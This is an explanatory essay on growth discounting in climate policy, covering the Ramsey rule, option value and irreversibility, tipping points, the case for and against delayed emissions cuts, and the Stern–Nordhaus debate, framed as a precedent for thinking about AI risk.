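# Climate tipping points and the argument that richer descendants can pay: a precedent for AI risk

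## Why richer descendants might be left to pay, and what the argument assumes

Discounting, in economics, means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it falls. Climate policy depends on it because most of the people who would pay to cut emissions are alive today, while many of those who would benefit are not yet born. One reason to discount is that future people will probably be richer, so a given loss will hurt them less and they will have more money to repair it. Discounting for this reason is called growth discounting. Climate economists have spent about fifty years testing whether it holds for damage that may be irreversible. Their work is relevant to advanced AI because some people expect AI to bring both very fast growth and irreversible harm.

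At its best, the argument is about fairness, though it is easily mistaken for selfishness. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, the average person in a century will consume about seven times as much as the average person does now. A government that taxes people today to spare those descendants a small loss would be taking from the poor to give to the rich. Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that helping today's poor would have been a heavy burden even for wealthy Victorians, while today's billionaires could do far more for them and still be extremely well off. By the same reasoning, it may be unfair to ask even those billionaires to deal with future poverty if people later on will be much richer.

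### The Ramsey rule

Economists express this in a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and economist whose 1928 paper inspired the formula but does not contain it. Van der Ploeg (2020) derives it in *Discounting and Climate Policy* by asking how much, X, someone should give up today to spare someone else the loss of one dollar t years from now.

The answer depends on what a dollar does for each of them. Write U(C) for the wellbeing a person gets from consumption C, and U′(C) for the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. Write δ for the rate at which wellbeing itself counts for less because it comes later. Then the sacrifice is just worth making when

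X · U′(C₀) = e^(−δt) · U′(Cₜ)

The left side is the wellbeing the person today gives up, and the right side is the wellbeing the later person keeps, discounted for how far in the future it comes.

To get further one needs a shape for U. The usual choice makes U′(C) equal to C^(−η), where η, the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With η at 1, doubling someone's consumption halves what an extra dollar is worth to them. With η at 2, doubling it cuts the worth of the dollar to a quarter. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, the two sides balance at

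X = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

and the discount rate on consumption is therefore

r = δ + ηg

This is the Ramsey rule. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, describes the rate r as a hurdle, since a sacrifice of consumption today improves the whole path of consumption only if it earns a return above r.

The two terms on the right are morally unrelated. The rate δ is pure time preference. With a positive δ, a headache a hundred years from now matters less than an equally painful headache today, purely because of the date. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called this "ethically indefensible", though he also worked out what followed if people did it anyway. The term ηg doesn't depend on the date, and its reasoning would apply equally to a rich person alive now. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, observes that an economist could account for future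 people's wealth by weighting rich and poor explicitly, with no separate discount rate for time.

Much of the disagreement between economists and philosophers comes from confusing the discounting of commodities with the discounting of wellbeing. As John Broome explains in *Discounting the Future*, economists typically discount commodities, while philosophers typically have wellbeing in mind, and there are sound reasons to discount most commodities. Someone can hold that every person's wellbeing counts equally, whenever they live, and still use a high discount rate on dollars.

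Richer descendants may even have to be left to pay, because weighing their wellbeing equally with ours can demand very large sacrifices now. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, reports Kenneth Arrow's calculation that, on plausible-looking assumptions, a δ of zero obliges people to save more than two thirds of their income for posterity. In Ramsey's own illustration, a family earning £500 a year would save about £300 of it. People often complain that moral theories demand too much of the rich for the sake of the poor, but Greaves points out that here the beneficiaries are already richer than the people making the sacrifice. Arrow took the result as a reason for a positive δ. Others keep δ at zero and conclude that η must be higher, which gives less weight to extra consumption by richer people. This lowers the required saving while still counting everyone's wellbeing equally.

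For example, if η is 2, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and there is no pure time preference, then r is 4 percent. Over 100 years, consumption rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. An extra dollar is then worth 1/7.4², or about 1/55, of what it is worth today. A dollar lost 100 years from now therefore counts for about 1.8 cents, only because people will be richer. The table compares this with other cases.

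| δ | η | g | r | A dollar lost in 100 years counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2 | 0% | 1.5% | 22 cents |
| 0% | 1 | 2% | 2% | 14 cents |
| 0% | 2 | 2% | 4% | 1.8 cents |
| 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.4 cents |
| 0% | 2 | −1% | −2% | 7.39 dollars |

Growth usually contributes more to the discount rate than pure time preference (δ) does, though philosophers focus mostly on δ. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, gives the usual ranges as 0 to 1.5 percent for δ, 0.5 to 4 for η and 1 to 3 percent for g. The growth term, ηg, can therefore range from 0.5 to 12 percent. At the bottom of that range, a dollar lost a century from now counts for 61 cents today, and at the top for less than a thousandth of a cent. Greaves attributes almost all of the disagreement between Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over climate policy to a much smaller gap, between their discount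 rates of 1.4 and 5 percent.

Derek Parfit, a philosopher at Oxford, objected that even if future people are richer on average, some will be no better off than we are, or worse off, and that it is wrong to discount their wellbeing because they happen to live at the same time as the rich. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that in a growing world the rich of the future are the right people to help the poor of the future. That is a reasonable answer about who should help, but it assumes that the help can wait until then.

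### What growth does to the price of carbon

Discount rates enter climate policy mostly through integrated assessment models, which simulate an economy together with a simplified climate. Their best-known output is the social cost of carbon, the present value of all the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does over time. In the textbook case, a government that wants the right amount of emissions sets a carbon tax equal to the social cost of carbon.

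Van der Ploeg works through a version simple enough to do by hand. World output is 80 trillion dollars, each trillion tonnes of carbon warms the planet by 1.8°C, and damage is a share of output that depends on the temperature. With δ = 0, η = 2 and growth of 2 percent, the social cost is 18.5 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. Raising δ to 1.5 percent lowers it to 10.6 dollars. Keeping δ at 0 and lowering η to 1.5 doubles the original figure to 37 dollars.

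Growth affects this calculation in two ways. Richer descendants mind a lost dollar less, but because damage is a share of output, a bigger economy also loses more dollars. The result therefore depends on the gap between r and g, which in the base case is 4 minus 2 percent. If η is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth makes no difference to the social cost of carbon. So descendants' greater wealth is a weaker reason for leaving climate damage to them than it seems from the 1.8 cents figure, unless η is well above 1 or the damage grows more slowly than the economy.

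### Put the money in capital instead

A second argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about what a dollar is worth to the rich. Suppose that cutting emissions today would prevent some amount of damage in 2126. The money this costs could be invested instead, and at a return of 4 percent, about 2 cents becomes a dollar in a century. If the investment would grow to more than the damage, descendants could repair the damage, or accept compensation for it, and have money left over. Someone who cares about them as much as about anyone alive should then want to leave them the investment.

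This is a strong argument, and it is attractive partly because it relies on few ethical assumptions. Samida and Weisbach defend discounting on Paretian grounds, meaning that a change is an improvement when it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They also hold that, under reasonable conditions, even a committed egalitarian should keep distribution out of the weights in cost-benefit analysis. In an ideal economy the two arguments give the same discount rate, because people would save until the return on capital fell to δ + ηg.

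Actual economies are not ideal, so the argument depends on what would happen to the money if the project didn't go ahead. Greaves distinguishes whether a project is better than consuming the money now, which the Ramsey rule answers, from whether it is better than another investment, which depends on the return to capital. If capital earns 5 percent, a climate project earns 3 percent and the Ramsey rate is 2 percent, investing in capital is the best use of the money, but the project is still better than consuming it now. An opponent of the project can therefore appeal to the 5 percent return only if they intend to invest the money elsewhere.

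Market interest rates are also an unreliable guide to how an investment affects future generations. Kelleher, following Broome, notes that they measure private returns and leave out effects on third parties. A coal-fired power station can earn its owners a good return while adding to the damage that their profits are supposed to pay to repair.

The best-known reply, from Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit's *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), concerns whether the compensation will be paid. Suppose a policy will cause some children to be born with serious disabilities, and we intend to compensate them. Compensating a child born decades from now costs us less today than compensating one born next year, because the money we set aside has longer to grow. That lower cost gives us a reason to be less concerned about the later case, but only if we do set the money aside.

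Kelleher says that Nordhaus calculates the efficient carbon tax without reporting or recommending the transfers of income between generations that would have to go with it. Standard cost-benefit analysis likewise passes a policy if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. As Kelleher remarks, the fact that a poor person could have been fully compensated does not justify a rich person's gain at their expense.

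A fund that has to last a century also faces the risk that a generation in between will spend it. Ramsey recognized this risk, and his theory assumes that there is "no chance of our savings being selfishly consumed by a subsequent generation". It is hard to think of an institution that could guarantee this.

Cowen and Parfit's reply is much weaker against growth discounting in the Ramsey rule. If ordinary growth makes descendants seven times richer, they won't need a fund from us. They can pay to repair the damage from their own income, provided that money can repair it.

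### What both arguments need

Stripped down, the case for leaving the bill to richer descendants rests on three conditions:

1. Wealth can replace what is lost.
2. The wealth arrives whatever happens.
3. People can still buy the remedy later.

The condition about replacement enters through C, the Ramsey rule's symbol for consumption. C combines food, housing, air quality and everything else into a single quantity, so more of one good makes up for less of another. Greaves warns that a single index can lead people to forget that the relative prices of goods change over time, which matters a great deal for goods without substitutes.

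The assumption that descendants will be richer enters the rule through g, the growth rate. Because the rule takes growth as an input, it works well for small changes to an otherwise secure future but badly for a loss big enough to change the growth rate. The reason for discounting such a loss is that descendants will be rich, and that depends on the loss not happening. Ramsey assumed that no misfortune would "sweep away accumulations", but a few pages later he admitted that wars and earthquakes were the most serious factor he had neglected, since they destroy principal as well as interest. Mintz-Woo points out that the rule still works if consumption falls. The growth term turns negative, and future losses count for more than present ones. In the last row of the table, a dollar lost in a century counts for more than seven dollars lost today. Growth discounting therefore does not justify waiting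 if waiting is what makes people poorer.

The remaining condition is that descendants can still buy the remedy, and the Ramsey rule has no term for this. The rule puts a value today on a loss at a given date, but it doesn't account for whether anyone at that date will be able to prevent or repair the loss. For most of what economists discount, such as roads, dams and flood defences, they will be able to, because people who find that they built too little can build more.

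Some physical systems are harder to restore once damaged, and four terms help to describe them. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further push moves a system into a different state. As an ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which melts it faster, and beyond some point the melting can continue without further warming. A change is irreversible if nobody can undo it on the timescale that matters to the people it affects. The timescale needs stating because a forest that takes three centuries to grow back is permanently lost to everyone alive today, even though the loss is temporary on a geological timescale. The point of commitment is the moment after which nobody can prevent a loss, even if nobody feels it yet. The transition time is the time between crossing a threshold and bearing its full damage.

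An ice sheet can pass its tipping point long before the damage comes, so people may commit their descendants to a higher sea level while the sea has hardly risen. This is a problem for the argument for waiting until people are richer, because they may cross the threshold while they are still rich and unharmed enough to think they have plenty of time.

### The sequencing objection

The sequencing objection is that people cannot always buy the remedy later, because some protections must be in place before the wealth arrives. The name is a convenient label. Economists, philosophers and climate scientists have made the argument under several other names, often as part of an argument about something else.

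Suppose a certain protection costs 100 billion dollars at any time in the next 30 years and can't be bought at any price after that. Suppose also that δ is 1.5 percent and the growth term is 4 percent, so r is 5.5 percent. Waiting until year 50 would forfeit the protection, even though waiting looks like a bargain because 100 billion dollars in that year has a present value of only 6.4 billion.

A higher δ does not change this. At a pure time preference of 10 percent a year, far above what anyone in the climate debate proposes, the present value of the payment in year 50 drops to about 90 million dollars, but the payment still buys nothing. The discount rate only sets the weight of later costs and benefits, so it cannot restore an option that has become physically impossible. The objection can therefore hold even if Ramsey was quite wrong about ethics and δ should be high, because the deadline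 stays the same.

A high δ does shrink the loss as well as the cost of preventing it, and if δ is high enough, the loss may not be worth preventing at any price. But that implies descendants should go without, not that they should be left to pay. This is much harder to defend because it assumes their wellbeing counts for little, and growth discounting was attractive because nobody had to say that. A large growth term can lead to the same conclusion without that assumption, on the ground that rich people will hardly miss what they have lost. But that argument again depends entirely on the assumption that wealth can replace the loss.

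The objection applies only where a point of commitment exists and comes before the wealth does. It doesn't affect growth discounting for damage that builds up gradually and that money can repair. Even where the objection applies, a known deadline is no reason to buy everything at once. In the example, the buyer can still wait until year 30, when the present value of the cost is about 19 billion dollars.

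It also leaves open who should bear the cost. Beard and Kaczmarek say that it is not technically possible to tax the future to benefit the present, and nobody can send goods back in time. Kelleher, however, describes an arrangement in which present people borrow to consume more in exchange for polluting less, and future people repay the loan. In real terms, the present generation would build more protection and less of other kinds of capital, and its descendants would inherit both the protection and the debt. Richer descendants would then be paying, in line with the fairness argument, for protection that their ancestors had bought before it was too late.

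## 1974 to 2005: irreversible choices and the case for waiting

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, both published in 1974, worked out what it is worth to keep a choice open. The standard case is a piece of wild land that somebody wants to develop and that nobody can restore afterwards. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the average value of preserving the land with the value of developing it. If people will know more later, this comparison leaves out the value of being able to act on what they learn, which they can do only if they have kept the land.

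Suppose a company wants to dam a valley. The dam would earn 12 in each of two periods but permanently destroy the valley. Left untouched, the valley earns nothing in the first period. In the second, there is a 50% chance that one of its plants turns out to yield a drug, which would make the valley worth 40. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The example ignores discounting.

| Choice in the first period | If the valley proves valuable | If it proves worthless | Average |
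|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dam | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Wait, but learn nothing before choosing again | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait, and learn the valley's worth before choosing again | 40 | 12 | 26 |

Without learning, a company that waits does best to keep the valley in the second period too, which yields 20 on average, compared with 12 from a late dam. Building at once is better still, at 24. With learning, the company that waits keeps the valley if it is valuable and builds the dam if it isn't, which raises the average to 26. The option value is 6, the difference between 26 and 20, and it is enough to make waiting better than building at once.

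*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) defines it this way, as what learning adds for someone who has already chosen to wait. *Quasi-option value*, a guide from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares waiting with the best choice for someone who must decide today, which gives a figure of 2 (26 minus 24). The company should wait under either definition.

Nobody in the example is averse to risk, so the gain comes entirely from being able to choose differently in the two cases. If nobody will learn anything, preserving the valley beats building only when the chance of the drug is above 60 percent, but with learning, a 43 percent chance is enough.

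However, the information must arrive whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann assume this explicitly, and it is reasonable for wild species, because people learn a plant's uses by studying it, not by developing the land where it grows. Their example is a perennial relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They gave preservation only a one in four chance of any benefit, so its expected future value was 0.76 billion dollars, against 3.11 billion for development. The option value was still 0.33 billion, so developing the land at once was worthwhile only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

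Discounting shrinks option value as it does any future sum of money. If the second period of the dam example comes ten years after the first and the discount rate is 5.5 percent, waiting is worth 15 and building is worth about 19, so the company should build rather than wait. At 1 percent, it should still wait. The sequencing objection holds at any discount rate, but the rate affects how much people should pay to keep a choice open until they know more.

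The 1974 result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, and economists later disputed how far it extends to choices of degree, such as how much carbon to emit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the result holds more widely than most economists recognise, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept uneven consumption over time. In the usual utility function, a high η represents this unwillingness and also makes growth discounting strong. On the size of the effect, the OECD reports an estimate for forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary values accurately.

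### The case for cutting later

Most economic models of the 1990s supported a slow start to cutting emissions, although option value seems to favour protecting the climate first and learning more later. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, later called this pattern the climate policy ramp: modest emissions cuts in the near term, followed by sharp cuts in the medium and long term.

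The reasoning is that while capital is scarce and productive, the best returns come from machines, technology and education, including research into low-carbon energy. As societies get richer, the climate damage they can avoid grows along with their economies, and it becomes efficient to move money from other investments into cutting emissions. According to Dasgupta's *Discounting climate change* (2008), Nordhaus argued in his 1994 book that investing in this order would be fairer as well as more efficient, especially if the early investment went to poor countries.

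The ramp therefore works only if people invest the money. Nordhaus stressed that the result had survived more than a decade of revisions and many different models. But the models had much in common. David Kelly and Charles Kolstad, whose survey he cited for the consensus, made the result conditional on "calibrated interest rates and low future economic growth". Nordhaus added that the right timing depends on how far climate change and its damage are irreversible.

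The economist Thomas Schelling made an argument about fairness in *Intergenerational Discounting* (1995). He wrote that cutting emissions redistributes income, because the people who pay are different from the people who benefit. Impatience about one's own consumption therefore has little to do with it. If the people who benefit will be richer, the redistribution is odd, because we rarely take from poorer people on purpose to give to richer ones.

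Five years later, in *Intergenerational and International Discounting* (2000), Schelling expected developed countries to bear the costs for at least the first 50 years, while the benefits would go to countries that were then undeveloped. This would move consumption from richer people to poorer ones, as foreign aid does.

In an invented example, a payer in a rich country consumes 30,000 dollars a year and a person in a poor country consumes 3,000. If consumption in the poor country grows by 2 percent a year, that person's descendants will each consume about 13,250 dollars a year in 75 years. With η at 2 and no pure time preference, growth discounting makes a dollar to those descendants worth about a twentieth as much as a dollar to their ancestor. But it is still worth about five times as much as a dollar to the rich payer. The descendants will be richer than their ancestor, as the argument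 assumes, but poorer than the person who would pay.

This doesn't settle the matter in favour of early cuts. In the same example, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to the poor person today as to the payer. If cutting emissions is foreign aid, it has to be compared with aid to people who are poor now, which brings back the argument for investing elsewhere first. As before, that argument holds only if somebody actually sends the aid.

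Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, made a third case for delay, which did not require accepting more climate damage for the sake of growth. They asked how the world should reach a given concentration of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had drawn up illustrative paths that levelled off at 350 to 750 parts per million, but nobody had checked whether they were a realistic way to move away from fossil fuels. Wigley and his co-authors drew new paths to similar levels, on which emissions rise for longer and then fall faster.

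The IPCC's *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases* (1997) identifies four things that make one path cheaper than another:

- Power stations and buildings last for decades, and replacing them when they wear out is cheaper than scrapping them early.
- Low-carbon technology will probably improve.
- Discounting lowers the present value of costs that fall later.
- The path changes how much carbon people can emit in total. Carbon that they emit early has longer to pass into the oceans and plants. For a ceiling of 550 parts per million, the path with early cuts allowed 870 billion tonnes of carbon between 1991 and 2100, and the path with later cuts allowed 990 billion.

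Of the reasons to delay, only the discounting of later costs depends on how one weighs the future, so a person with a discount rate of zero could still favor waiting. The IPCC's 2001 assessment reported that when several groups modeled both a gradual and a faster start on the way to 550 parts per million, the gradual start was cheaper. The comparison assumed that everyone knew the right ceiling in advance, and it ignored any difference in damage along the way.

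This is the most defensible version of the argument that richer descendants can pay. They would pay to protect the climate in time rather than to repair it afterwards. The argument works if they can cut emissions as fast as the later path requires.

### The case against delay

In *The Economics of Global Warming* (1992), William Cline, an economist at the Institute for International Economics, had already argued for early and deep cuts in emissions. He looked 200 to 300 years ahead, when warming would be much greater than in the usual studies, which stopped at a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Christian Science Monitor's *Study Says Global Warming Will Hinder US Economy* reported that he estimated the damage at 6 to 20 percent of American output. The studies the IPCC reviewed put the loss to developed countries from 2.5°C of warming at 1 to 1.5 percent.

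Cline accepted that the future would be much richer but held that aggressive cuts were still worthwhile because the possible damage was so large. After giving extra weight to the bad cases, he found benefits of about 1.3 dollars for each dollar of cost. Dasgupta shows that this thin margin depends on Cline's choice of a low rate of pure time preference, and that Nordhaus got his ramp from a much higher one. Someone who thinks this rate should be high therefore has little reason to accept Cline's case.

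A better reply to the advocates of delay came from engineering. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, kept the fixed ceiling but asked what it costs to change an energy system quickly. In their model, the cost in a given year is proportional to

x² + D²A²

where x is the share of emissions that people have cut, A is the change in that share from the year before, and D is the time in years that the energy system takes to change. The x² term is the lasting cost of using less carbon, and D²A² is the cost of the transition.

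Because the rate of change, A, is squared, a faster transition costs more in total. Making the same change in half the time doubles A and quadruples the transition cost in each year. There are half as many years, so the total cost doubles.

Earlier models in effect set D at about 20 years, a fair average for cars, refineries and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 50 years at least as plausible, because roads and cities last longer than power stations and new energy sources had historically taken about 50 years to grow from 1 percent to 50 percent of their potential. They then compared starting to cut emissions in 1997 with starting in 2020.

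| Ceiling (parts per million) | D | Discount rate | Extra total cost of starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 50 years | 3% | 70% |
| 450 | 50 years | 5% | 72% |
| 450 | 20 years | 3% | 25% |
| 450 | 20 years | 5% | 32% |
| 550 | 50 years | 3% | 10% |
| 550 | 50 years | 5% | 8% |
| 550 | 20 years | 3% | 3% |
| 550 | 20 years | 5% | 2% |

The discount rate hardly matters here. A higher rate lowers the present value of the total cost, but the percentage added by starting late stays about the same, and even rises slightly for the lower ceiling. That percentage depends mainly on how close the ceiling is and how slowly the energy system changes. Wigley and his co-authors were right that waiting two decades would cost little with a ceiling of 550 parts per million, but with a ceiling of 450 they were right only if one ignored much of that inertia.

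Because nobody in 1997 knew which ceiling would be the right one, Ha-Duong and colleagues also supposed that 450, 550 and 650 were equally likely and that the answer would arrive in 2020. The cheapest plan was then to cut emissions by 9 to 14 percent by 2020, compared with 3 to 7 percent if everyone knew from the start that the ceiling was 550. The average ceiling is the same in both cases, but uncertainty justifies more early cutting because a late rush to 450 costs more than some unnecessary cuts on the way to 650. In the case with the most early cutting, moving the answer from 2020 to 2035 raised the best cut from 14 to 21 percent. So even with the answer expected later, it was best to cut emissions in the meantime, and to cut more if the answer would take longer to arrive.

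These results do depend on assigning a one in three probability to the strictest ceiling. Someone in 1997 who was confident that 550 parts per million was safe could have read the same table as support for waiting.

### Two things that nobody can undo

Option value can also be used to argue against early emissions cuts. A government that builds wind farms and closes coal mines cannot get the money back if climate change turns out to be mild. The economists Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck developed this point, arguing that if people will soon know more, they have a reason to delay irreversible spending as well as irreversible pollution. The OECD describes climate policy as a choice between these two irreversibilities.

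Suppose that cutting emissions costs 15, which cannot be recovered, and that without the cuts there is a 50% chance of damage worth 40 and otherwise none. Cutting now prevents damage worth 20 on average, for a net gain of 5. A government that waits until it knows whether the damage will occur pays the 15 only in the bad case, where it gains 25, so its average gain is 12.5. The chance to learn makes waiting the better choice, as it did with the valley.

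But that calculation assumed that delay neither makes any damage unavoidable nor makes the cuts more expensive. If part of the damage becomes unavoidable while the government waits, waiting is no better than acting now once that part reaches 37.5 percent. If delay also makes the cuts 70 percent more expensive, roughly as Ha-Duong and colleagues found for the strictest ceiling and the slowest energy system, the break-even point falls to about 11 percent.

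Slow-changing capital is also a reason both to wait and to act early. Ha-Duong and colleagues say that it raises the cost of cutting emissions too early and of speeding up cuts later. They proposed concentrating on the carbon content of new and replacement investment. If a utility has to build a power station anyway, choosing a cleaner one adds only the difference in price to what it could lose.

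The theory does not determine which irreversibility is bigger. That depends on how much of the damage people commit to while they wait, how much money they could lose by acting, and whether they learn anything by waiting. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the uncertainty. Learning is especially difficult with thresholds, because the surest way to find out where a tipping point lies is to cross it, whereas research can reveal what a plant in a valley is good for while the valley is still there.

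### The first catastrophe models

The models behind the ramp mostly assumed that climate damage rises smoothly with temperature. In the 1990s a few economists modelled a sudden collapse instead. They used a hazard rate, which is the probability that the collapse happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Harry Clarke and William Reed showed in 1994 how using a hazard rate turns a problem about an unpredictable event into an ordinary planning problem, which economists already knew how to solve.

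Their approach reveals two opposite effects. Suppose first that the hazard is 1 percent a year whatever people do, and that the collapse would destroy everything of value. The chance of getting through a century is then about 37 percent. A planner should add a percentage point to the discount rate for this hazard, because there may be nobody to enjoy what the present generation saves. A disaster that people cannot influence is therefore a reason to consume more now and worry less about pollution. But if each tonne of pollution makes the collapse a little more likely, that is a reason to pollute less. Which effect is stronger depends on how steeply the hazard rises with pollution and how much would be left after the collapse.

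In 1996, Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel considered a threshold at a fixed but unknown level of carbon in the atmosphere. If the world has reached a level without disaster, that level is safe and only going higher is dangerous, so the best policy may be to stop there. This conclusion is much more cautious than the ramp, but it depends on the collapse following immediately once the threshold is crossed. If a system can cross its threshold decades before anyone notices, the absence of disaster so far is very little evidence that the current level is safe.

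In 1999 Gjerde and colleagues combined gradual and catastrophic damage with a carbon cycle and a temperature model in one simulation. This let them trace how the risk of a catastrophe changes the best path for the economy and the climate.

This work had little effect on policy advice. The theoretical papers showed that a catastrophe could justify strong action, but they left out the economic growth on which the argument about richer descendants depends. Gjerde and colleagues did not turn their results into a carbon tax that a finance ministry could compare with Nordhaus's. That comparison became possible only with the hazard-rate models of the 2010s. In 1997 the IPCC accepted that thresholds might exist and that small changes in climate could have disproportionate effects, but it judged that too little was known to say where any threshold lay. Economists could therefore justify a large hazard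 rate about as well as a small one.

One could also take thresholds seriously and still see no need to hurry. Parry (1992), in *Global Warming Catastrophes and the Costs of Delaying Action*, supposed that the world might one day have to hold greenhouse gases below a critical level, and calculated what that would cost depending on the policies followed until then. Even with a cost for shifting capital out of carbon-heavy industries, the emission cuts then under discussion for the next 15 years, to 2007, made little difference to the later cost.

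## 2006 to 2008: Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

In 2005 Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, asked Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, to review the economics of climate change. Stern published his review of nearly 700 pages in October 2006. He estimated that unchecked climate change would cost 5 to 20 percent of world output "now and forever", and that avoiding most of it would cost about 1 percent.

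Stern's advice differed greatly from the climate policy ramp. Weitzman (2007) wrote in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* that Stern's plan meant cutting emissions by about 3 percent a year, starting more or less immediately, and that under it the planet would warm by about 2°C in a century. On the ramp, warming would reach about 2.5°C by then and keep rising.

Both sides agreed that descendants would be richer, but disagreed about what follows from that. Dasgupta notes that Cline, Nordhaus and Stern all expected output per person to grow by 1 to 2 percent a year for at least a century, even without action on emissions.

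### How Stern reached his figures

Stern held that the only good reason to give later wellbeing less weight is that later people might not exist. He put the risk of human extinction at 0.1 percent a year, which gives humanity about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, and used that figure as δ. (The catastrophe models of the 1990s had treated an unavoidable hazard in the same way.) He set η at 1 and growth at 1.3 percent, so the Ramsey rule gave

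r = 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%

His team then ran an integrated assessment model called PAGE many times, varying the uncertain assumptions, and averaged wellbeing across the runs. To express the damage as one number, they imagined a world without climate change in which consumption starts lower but grows steadily at 1.3 percent a year. They calculated how much lower it would have to start to give the same average wellbeing as the damaged world. The loss "now and forever" is that reduction, expressed as a percentage.

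| Response of the climate | Damage included | Average loss | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Markets and catastrophe | 5.0% | 0.6 to 12.3% |
| Baseline | Also health and environment | 10.9% | 2.2 to 27.4% |
| High | Markets and catastrophe | 6.9% | 0.9 to 16.5% |
| High | Also health and environment | 14.4% | 2.7 to 32.6% |

The 20 percent figure comes from a rough further adjustment for the fact that poor countries would suffer most.

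Nordhaus looked at when the damage behind the 14.4 percent would occur. The projected average loss was below 1 percent of world output in 2050, 2.9 percent by 2100 and 13.8 percent by 2200. The loss "now", meaning today, appeared to be zero.

A rough calculation shows how these numbers lead to 14.4 percent. With η at 1, losing a given share of consumption counts the same in any year, apart from the discount of 0.1 percent a year for the risk of extinction. The loss "now and forever" is therefore close to a weighted average of the yearly losses, with about 82 percent of the weight falling after 2200. If losses average 5 percent until 2200 and stay at 13.8 percent afterwards, the weighted average is about 12 percent. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from averaging wellbeing across runs, which gives extra weight to the worst ones. With δ at 1.5 percent, only about 5 percent of the weight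 would fall after 2200.

At 1.3 percent growth, consumption per person in 2200 would be about 12 times what it was in 2006. After a 13.8 percent loss, it would still be nearly 11 times the 2006 level. Anyone persuaded by growth discounting will wonder why people in 2006 should have made sacrifices for people so much richer.

### The wrinkle in 2200

Nordhaus pressed this point with an example. Suppose scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will reduce output very slightly forever, starting in 2200. How large a one-time payment should people make today to remove it?

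In his working paper of November 2006, Nordhaus assumes that the wrinkle costs 0.01 percent of output, and Stern's method justifies paying 15 percent of a year's world consumption, about 7 trillion dollars, to remove it. In the published article of 2007, he raises the cost to 0.1 percent, and the justified payment rises to 56 percent, or about 30 trillion dollars.

The published figures are the ones to use. With η at 1 and a constant population, the largest share s of this year's consumption worth paying to avoid a permanent loss of a share ε, starting in T years, satisfies

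−ln(1 − s) = ε · e^(−δT) / δ

Nordhaus imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate system that would reduce consumption by 0.1 percent forever, starting in 194 years. At Stern's time discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, preventing it would justify giving up 56 percent of one year's world consumption today. Nordhaus's working paper had used a smaller wrinkle of 0.01 percent and put the justified sacrifice at 15 percent, nearly twice the roughly 8 percent that Stern's parameters imply.

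In the corrected example, half of the value of removing the wrinkle comes from avoiding losses after about 2890. If δ is 1.5 percent and η is 2, the justified payment falls from 56 percent of a year's consumption to less than 0.02 percent.

Paying 56 percent seems absurd, perhaps for two reasons. The losses are tiny and remote, and people in 2190 will be far richer and have two more centuries of technology, so they could presumably remove the wrinkle themselves. Nordhaus's example excludes this second possibility because it compares paying today with never paying. A reader who rejects the payment for the second reason is assuming that the remedy will still be available later, which doesn't depend on the discount rate.

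### One percent now for five percent later

Weitzman reduced the dispute to a single exchange. Should the world give up 1 percent of its output now to prevent a loss of 5 percent of output in a century? The ratio of benefit to cost is

B/C = 5 · e^(100(g − r))

As with van der Ploeg's social cost of carbon, the answer depends on the gap between r and g. Subtracting g from both sides of the Ramsey rule gives

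r − g = δ + (η − 1)g

If η is 1, the last term is zero and growth drops out. If an economy becomes seven times richer, losing 5 percent of output means losing seven times as many dollars as it would today. With η at 1, each dollar matters a seventh as much, so the loss is as bad as it would be today. With η at 2, each dollar matters a forty-ninth as much, so the loss is a seventh as bad.

Stern's choice of η therefore removed growth discounting for damage that grows in proportion to the economy, whether he expected growth of 1 percent or 5 percent. Weitzman called this "stacking the deck". He suggested that most economists would prefer 2 percent for δ, 2 for η and 2 percent for g, which makes r 6 percent. The table applies his formula to these values and some others.

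| δ | η | g | r | r − g | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5% | 5.1% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.2 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.1 |
| 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 4% | 0.09 |
| 0% | 3 | 2% | 6% | 4% | 0.09 |

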